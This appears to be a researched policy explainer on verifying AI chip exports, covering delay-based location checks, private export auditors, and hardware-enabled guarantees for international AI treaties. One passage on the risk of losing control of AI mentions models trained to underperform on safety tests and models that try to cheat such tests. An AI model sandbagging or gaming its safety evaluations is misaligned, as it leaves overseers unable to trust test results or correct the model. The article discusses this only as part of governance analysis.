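The check reveals which chip answered, when, and that it is within a certain distance of the landmark. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, it reveals neither the chip's exact location nor the data it is processing. In the Osaka example, the check would show only that the chip was somewhere in a circle 1,866 km across.

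More landmarks would locate chips more precisely. Brass and Aarne cite methods with a typical error under 10 km where landmarks are dense, and they suggest that regulators could use location data to find large clusters of chips and roughly estimate the size of the models companies train on them. A foreign company could reasonably object to this, because it goes well beyond catching smugglers. The more modest version, in which the landmark records only whether the chip passed, would avoid most of this problem.

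In response to critics, CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that companies would keep the location data unless there was evidence of diversion. Brass and Aarne leave open who should run the checks and what oversight would prevent misuse.

The check doesn't show who is using the chip, which protects customers but limits its value for enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This objection has become more important because a data center could break a recent BIS rule without moving any chips. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and requires data centers to have a license to use controlled chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China,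 as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Export auditors

A visit to a data center can reveal things that a landmark can't, but BIS has few people to send. It has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and it makes about 1,500 checks a year across all the goods it controls. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Aarne and Erich Grunewald, proposes requiring importers of certain goods to hire a private auditor accredited by BIS. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS, and chip manufacturers could apply for accreditation. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalize an auditor that didn't carry it out.

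An auditor would visit randomly chosen data centers, check that the number of servers was right, and inspect a few more closely. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so each one would cost about $3,000. That might pay for a local inspector, but probably not for a team flying in from abroad. The percentage implies a price of $50,000 per chip, twice the H100 figure above. At $25,000 per chip, inspections would cost 0.01% of the purchase price. Even if each one cost five times as much, the total would be only 0.05%, so the case for auditors doesn't depend on these exact figures.

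The 95% figure depends on auditors visiting larger sites more often. Suppose they choose sites at random, with each site's chance of being chosen proportional to its number of chips, and never miss a diversion when they visit. A site with 10,000 of the million chips would have a 98.5% chance of at least one visit in six months, but a site with 500 chips would have only a 19% chance. Most chips are likely to be in big data centers, but smugglers can choose to work through small ones.

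Small sites are also cheap to cover. Two guaranteed visits a year to a site with 500 chips would cost about $6,000, or 0.024% of the chips' $25 million cost at the same implied price. A sensible program would probably add these visits for new or little-known buyers.

Smugglers may also set up dummy servers, as the defendants in the warehouse case allegedly did, but random selection helps auditors catch them. If a fifth of the servers at a site were fake, an auditor who examined ten at random would find at least one fake about 89% of the time.

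A harder problem is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. The same arrangement in financial auditing has produced some famous failures, including Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron. Auditors might compete by being lenient unless BIS rechecked some sites itself. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the program, which would leave little time for repeat inspections.

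BIS could make auditing a condition of export licenses, or waive the license requirement for exporters that use an approved auditor. The November rule makes both options more useful because, according to Morrison Foerster, advanced chips now generally need a license for export to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for many US-headquartered buyers.

### Timing first, then a visit

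*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 IAPS guide for policymakers by Bruna Avellar and co-authors, combines these methods. It covers measures that could be in place in about a year. Avellar and her co-authors suggest using timing checks first, then a video inspection or a site visit when something looks wrong.

Suppose 2,000 chips in a Malaysian data center normally respond to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur within 1 ms, and one week 300 of them stop responding. The auditor asks for a live video tour and chooses which racks to see. If the chips aren't there, or the explanation for the missing responses is poor, an inspector visits.

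This saves a lot of travel, as long as there aren't too many false alarms. If half of the chips that are where they should be failed the check, as they might under the strictest timing limit, the first layer would be almost useless. But chips in the same building share a connection and would tend to fail together, so investigators would mostly be following up on sites, and there are far fewer sites than chips.

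Video is the weak part of the plan. Avellar and her co-authors warn that an operator could stage the tour or generate the footage with AI. It therefore seems reasonable to use video to decide which sites to visit first, but risky to close a case on the basis of a good video.

To catch what location checks miss, exporters following the guide would also search corporate records for hidden links between a buyer and restricted companies, and compare the buyer's stated use of the chips with its actual business. The guide, written before the November rule, notes that cloud providers could run similar checks on their customers if BIS began to regulate remote access.

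### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association's suggestion that tracking may be infeasible is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports that developers have already demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia H100s, and AI Frontiers describes the change to the chips as a firmware update. Representative Bill Foster also says that Nvidia privately considers tracking feasible, although Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) notes that Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

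Nvidia wouldn't discuss whether its Fleet Intelligence software could prevent smuggling. Its caution is fair, because it is much easier to build software that helps honest customers track their chips than a check that works on dishonest ones.

The narrow test doesn't need real-time tracking, which Tech Policy Press argues isn't feasible at scale, partly because it would need vast infrastructure. A chip could respond once a week, and the test might need a few dozen to a few hundred ordinary servers.

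The most thorough independent assessment is "Tracking AI Chips", by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published in CSET's *Reports* in September 2026. It examines whether physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. Video inspections failed the security criterion, which is another reason to doubt the middle step of the IAPS guide.

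They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and delay-based checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every one. This strongly supports IAPS's choice of method, but the result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how smugglers respond. Feldgoise acknowledges that delay-based checks have serious limitations, recommends inspections as a supplement, and thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter. There also seems to be no large public trial showing how often chips that haven't been diverted would fail the checks, though a chipmaker could find this out fairly cheaply.

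According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, so the licensing half of the 2024 proposal has at least one supporter in Congress.

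## Chip guarantees for international agreements

Location checks and inspections can show where a chip is, but a treaty on AI might also have to cover what the chip does. If the United States and China each promised not to train a model above a certain size, each would want proof that the other was keeping the promise, but neither would want the other's inspectors reading its code. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is meant to provide that proof. It would seal each AI chip in a box with a small second processor, which could certify that the chip's work complied with the treaty without revealing the work itself.

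The idea came from David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann developed it in an August 2024 interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Chips would enforce agreed rules by themselves and never send out information without the owner's permission ("phone home").

ARIA then commissioned a three-part series, dated April 2025. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, is by the same four people and retreats from parts of their original vision. It argues that chips can't check many important rules alone and that early versions would need physical inspections. Inspectors need to know who owns the chips and where they are, so authorities could no longer expect to do without this information. The 2025 design makes enforcement optional and gives equal attention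 to chips that only prove what they have done.

### The processor and the box

In the main design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way to the AI chip. The processor can also read the chip's memory, encrypt outgoing data, sign statements about the work, and block anything that breaks a rule. It checks the computation itself, whereas the security module in the 2024 CNAS proposal mainly checks a chip's firmware and license. For existing servers, Petrie and Aarne would put the processor in the network card, which already handles traffic between machines and is fairly easy to replace.

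The secure enclosure protects the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure may be enough for verification, but one that has to enforce rules needs sensors, such as a fine conducting mesh in the walls whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. An alarm would wipe the secret keys and could destroy the chip with a burst of voltage. It would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

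An enclosure that protects AI chips from tampering is hard to build because the chips run hot and need repairs. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's walls without leaving room for a probe. Hardware also breaks often. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that nobody has to open the enclosure. They also concede that state attackers can probably break the best enclosures available today, at an unknown cost per device.

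### Who can change the rules

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, so changing them requires a firmware update. The processor holds the public keys of several approvers, probably major states or blocs, and accepts an update only if enough of them have signed it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest requiring every approver's signature for a new rule. Each update would expire after about three months, but a majority of approvers could extend the current rules.

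If the approvers were the United States, China and a bloc of smaller states, China could block a new limit, but the other two could extend the old rules to keep chips from locking down everywhere. The drawback is that the least worried approver would decide how strict the rules can get.

Extensions also create a loophole. After all three approvers sign a stricter rule, two of them could secretly extend the old one for their own data centers. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips attest to their firmware version, and they suggest signing devices that can't approve two conflicting versions, but they leave the details of those devices to further research.

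### A training limit under each kind of agreement

Developers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Suppose two states agree on a limit of 10^26 FLOP per training run. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (an illustrative figure), a data center with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days.

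In a verification-based agreement, the chips don't stop anyone from breaking the limit. They keep a record, roughly as follows:

1. Each guarantee processor starts a count of its own chip's operations at zero.
2. When the chip sends a result to another chip, the processor attaches a log of every chip that contributed and how many operations each one did.
3. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is in both logs, it keeps the higher count.
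4. At the end, the processors add up the counts and sign a receipt stating that the model took less than 10^26 FLOP.

Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents double counting. If chip A does 2,000 operations, and chip B does another 1,000 on the result and sends its output back to A, a single running total would give 5,000 instead of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

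The other state learns that this model stayed under the limit, but not the exact total, the training data or the model's design. It also needs to know that there was no second, larger model, so the developer has to account for all its computing capacity. The 100,000 chips can do about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If receipts show three training runs of 0.8 × 10^26 each and 0.7 × 10^26 used to serve customers, no capacity is left for a hidden run. The processors could check this sum themselves and release only the conclusion, though the other state would still need to know how many chips there were.

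The company could also disguise one big run as three by saving the first model and feeding it into the second run as "training data". This would show up in the logs as long as the model stayed on flexHEG chips. For data from outside those chips, Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring either an auditor's approval or a delay. With a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP in ten installments would take more than two years.

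In a rule-enforcing agreement, the processors keep the same log but block any operation that would take a run past 10^26 FLOP. The other state doesn't need proof of compliance for each run, because it agreed to the rule and trusts the hardware to enforce it. In principle, it doesn't learn that the run took place. A company that wanted to exceed the limit might need a license from the approvers, who would then learn about its plans. In practice, states would still want a registry and some inspections, since the hardware won't be perfect.

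A state can leave a verification-based agreement overnight by refusing to provide receipts, and then use its chips however it likes. To escape an agreement with enforced rules, it would have to break the boxes or make new chips. Other states would have time to respond if it made new chips, but they might not if it had a secret way to break the boxes.

### What states might use it for

Aarne and Petrie consider four dangers, starting with malicious use by groups such as terrorists. Chips could be built to stop working far from a trusted landmark, or to run only approved models with their safeguards in place. But a guarantee processor can't detect what someone intends to do with a result. Searching a computer system for weaknesses looks the same whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them.

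To reduce the risk of humans losing control of AI, states could prove that their models had passed safety tests, or that they had used an agreed amount of computing power to supervise them. The tests are the weak point, because developers can train models to underperform on them. It seems more promising to use chips for the more modest purpose of proving to rival states that a model tried to cheat its safety tests, since those states might otherwise dismiss the developer's warning as a trick to slow them down.

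A military drone might prove that its software requires human approval for certain actions. Aarne and Petrie call this speculative, and they have no solution yet to the problem of an army swapping in an unrestricted chip when war breaks out.

The last danger is that one state gets so far ahead in AI that others feel threatened and attack first. To prevent this, states could limit training, share their best models through sealed chips, or give each other a veto over large training runs. The leading state would probably prefer to promise only that it won't undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. That promise is much harder to verify, since the leading state could break it with an unforeseen technology, and by then the other states would have less power to object.

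### Why states might stay in

Critics of AI treaties argue that each side would be too tempted to cheat. Aarne and Petrie respond with a simple model of two rival blocs. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, winning an AI race is worth U, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. If a bloc cheats, the other finds out and the race resumes. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

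U × (1 − p) × q < 1

where p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and q is the chance that the first bloc to cheat wins if it doesn't.

| Value of winning (U) | Risk of catastrophe (p) | Cheating pays if the chance of winning (q) is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Aarne and Petrie's main example is the second row. (Their main text gives 1.5 as a minimum for U, but the argument works only if 1.5 is a maximum.) They think fast detection would keep q fairly close to 50%, because the other bloc would soon start racing too.

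The argument depends heavily on how much states want to win. Between equal rivals, a state gains by cheating whenever U × (1 − p) is more than 2, as in the last row. Aarne and Petrie estimate that U would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. They use 1.5 as a compromise between such a state and one that is content with what it has. With U at 10, an agreement between equals would hold only if the risk of catastrophe was above 80%. Most governments may well care more about security than dominance, but the agreement depends on both of the strongest ones doing so.

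States also have to fear the race. To support the 10% figure, Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They reason that the risk would be higher without coordination. But political leaders decide whether to join, and a leader who believes the risk is close to zero has little reason to do so.

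Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model's least realistic assumption is that losing is as bad as a catastrophe. Most governments would rather lose to a rival than see everyone die. If losing were worth 0.5, the 74% in the main example would fall to 61%. The model also assumes that the agreement removes the major risks. If the agreement removed only some of them, staying in would be worth less than 1.

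Getting the leading state to join in the first place may be harder. If that state thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and U is 1.5, it should join only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. The other side could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

Aarne and Petrie expect verification-based agreements to be more stable than enforced rules, because each side can respond as soon as it catches the other cheating. Under enforced rules, a state that secretly found a flaw in every box could unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked, then refuse to sign any update that fixed the flaw. However, if a verification-based agreement collapses, both sides have huge numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a race.

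### Chips outside the system

Millions of ordinary AI chips would already be in use when a new treaty began. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a census based on chipmakers' records, adding guarantee processors to some of the chips, and inspecting the others. They would probably exempt gaming GPUs, because anyone buying enough of them to matter would be easy to notice. They estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work, or between late 2030 and late 2034 if work started in January 2027.

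The census would miss some chips, especially if a government helped companies falsify their records, and better algorithms would make those hidden chips more useful every year. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same algorithms also help the developers with the most chips, who can use their stronger models for defense. This works only if defense keeps up with the threats, and having stronger models would give little protection if a small model were enough to help someone make a biological weapon.

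A state could also make new chips without the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie propose monitoring chip factories and relying on intelligence agencies to look for secret ones. They add that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, though China is trying to build one.

### Trusting a rival's design and factory

Even an open design can hide a weakness. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened an encryption standard called Dual_EC_DRBG. To address this, at least for the enclosure, Aarne and Petrie prefer that rival states design it together and justify every choice to each other's experts.

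If the blocs can't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would work only when the two processors agreed. This would stop either bloc from hiding a way around the rules, but either one could also shut down the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and a majority vote, though it is hard to see who would make a third processor that both blocs trusted.

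Aarne and Petrie also propose checking factories, with inspectors from each bloc on site and tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a saboteur rigged 1,000 devices, the sample would include at least one 63% of the time. With 100 rigged devices, this falls to under 10%. Sampling therefore works best against cheating that takes many devices, such as secretly training a big model. It works less well against stealing a model, which might take only one compromised device. Assigning devices to buyers at random would help, since the saboteur couldn't be sure of getting the rigged ones.

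### Abuse of the rules

Whoever controls the rules could use them to censor, spy or cripple a rival's industry. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie mainly rely on requiring every approver to agree to a rule change. They would also limit enforcement to specialized AI chips and suggest a permanent set of basic rights, such as the right to run anything on a small cluster. Permanent rights are hard to combine with security, though, because nobody could reliably fix a loophole in them later.

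Unanimity protects states from each other, but it protects citizens less when all the governments want the same restriction. A verification-only system is safer in that case because it gives nobody new power to stop chips. Governments could still order companies to prove what they were doing, and flexHEG would make those orders easier to enforce. Aarne and Petrie accept this, but argue that surveillance is already fairly easy for a determined state.

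### How close the technology is

The interim report described a prototype in progress that would use off-the-shelf parts and cost under $5,000 per unit. Petrie and colleagues did not intend it to meet their full security requirements. The 2025 roadmap proposes a $10 million to $100 million project, and its estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work before integration. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. That now looks unachievable, since no major chipmaker appears to have shipped even the simpler license design from 2024.

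Harack, Trager and 25 others, including Aarne, compare a wider range of options in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They conclude that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources. They don't think states can yet verify rules about computations in data centers, but expect this to be possible after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain hard to verify even then.

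One of their schemes would install simple, special-purpose hardware in data centers and leave the complicated checks to a single data center that both sides had verified. This seems easier than flexHEG in one important way, because rival states would have to agree on one complex facility instead of a complex processor beside every chip.

The inspections and location checks that CSET and IAPS assessed in 2026 are further along, but they solve an easier problem because they reveal little about what a chip is computing.

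| Method | What it can establish | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and location checks | Where chips are | About a year or less |
| Special-purpose hardware and a shared, verified data center | Whether computations follow agreed rules | A few years of serious effort |
| flexHEG added to existing servers | The same, with checks beside each chip | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
| flexHEG built into new chips | The same, with stronger enforcement | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips |

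The estimates for flexHEG come from the people proposing it, and all of the estimates assume a serious effort. States could start smaller. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if only a few trusted devices were available, states could use them just to test finished models. This wouldn't reveal a secret training run, but it would let rivals trust each other's test results without first replacing the world's chips.
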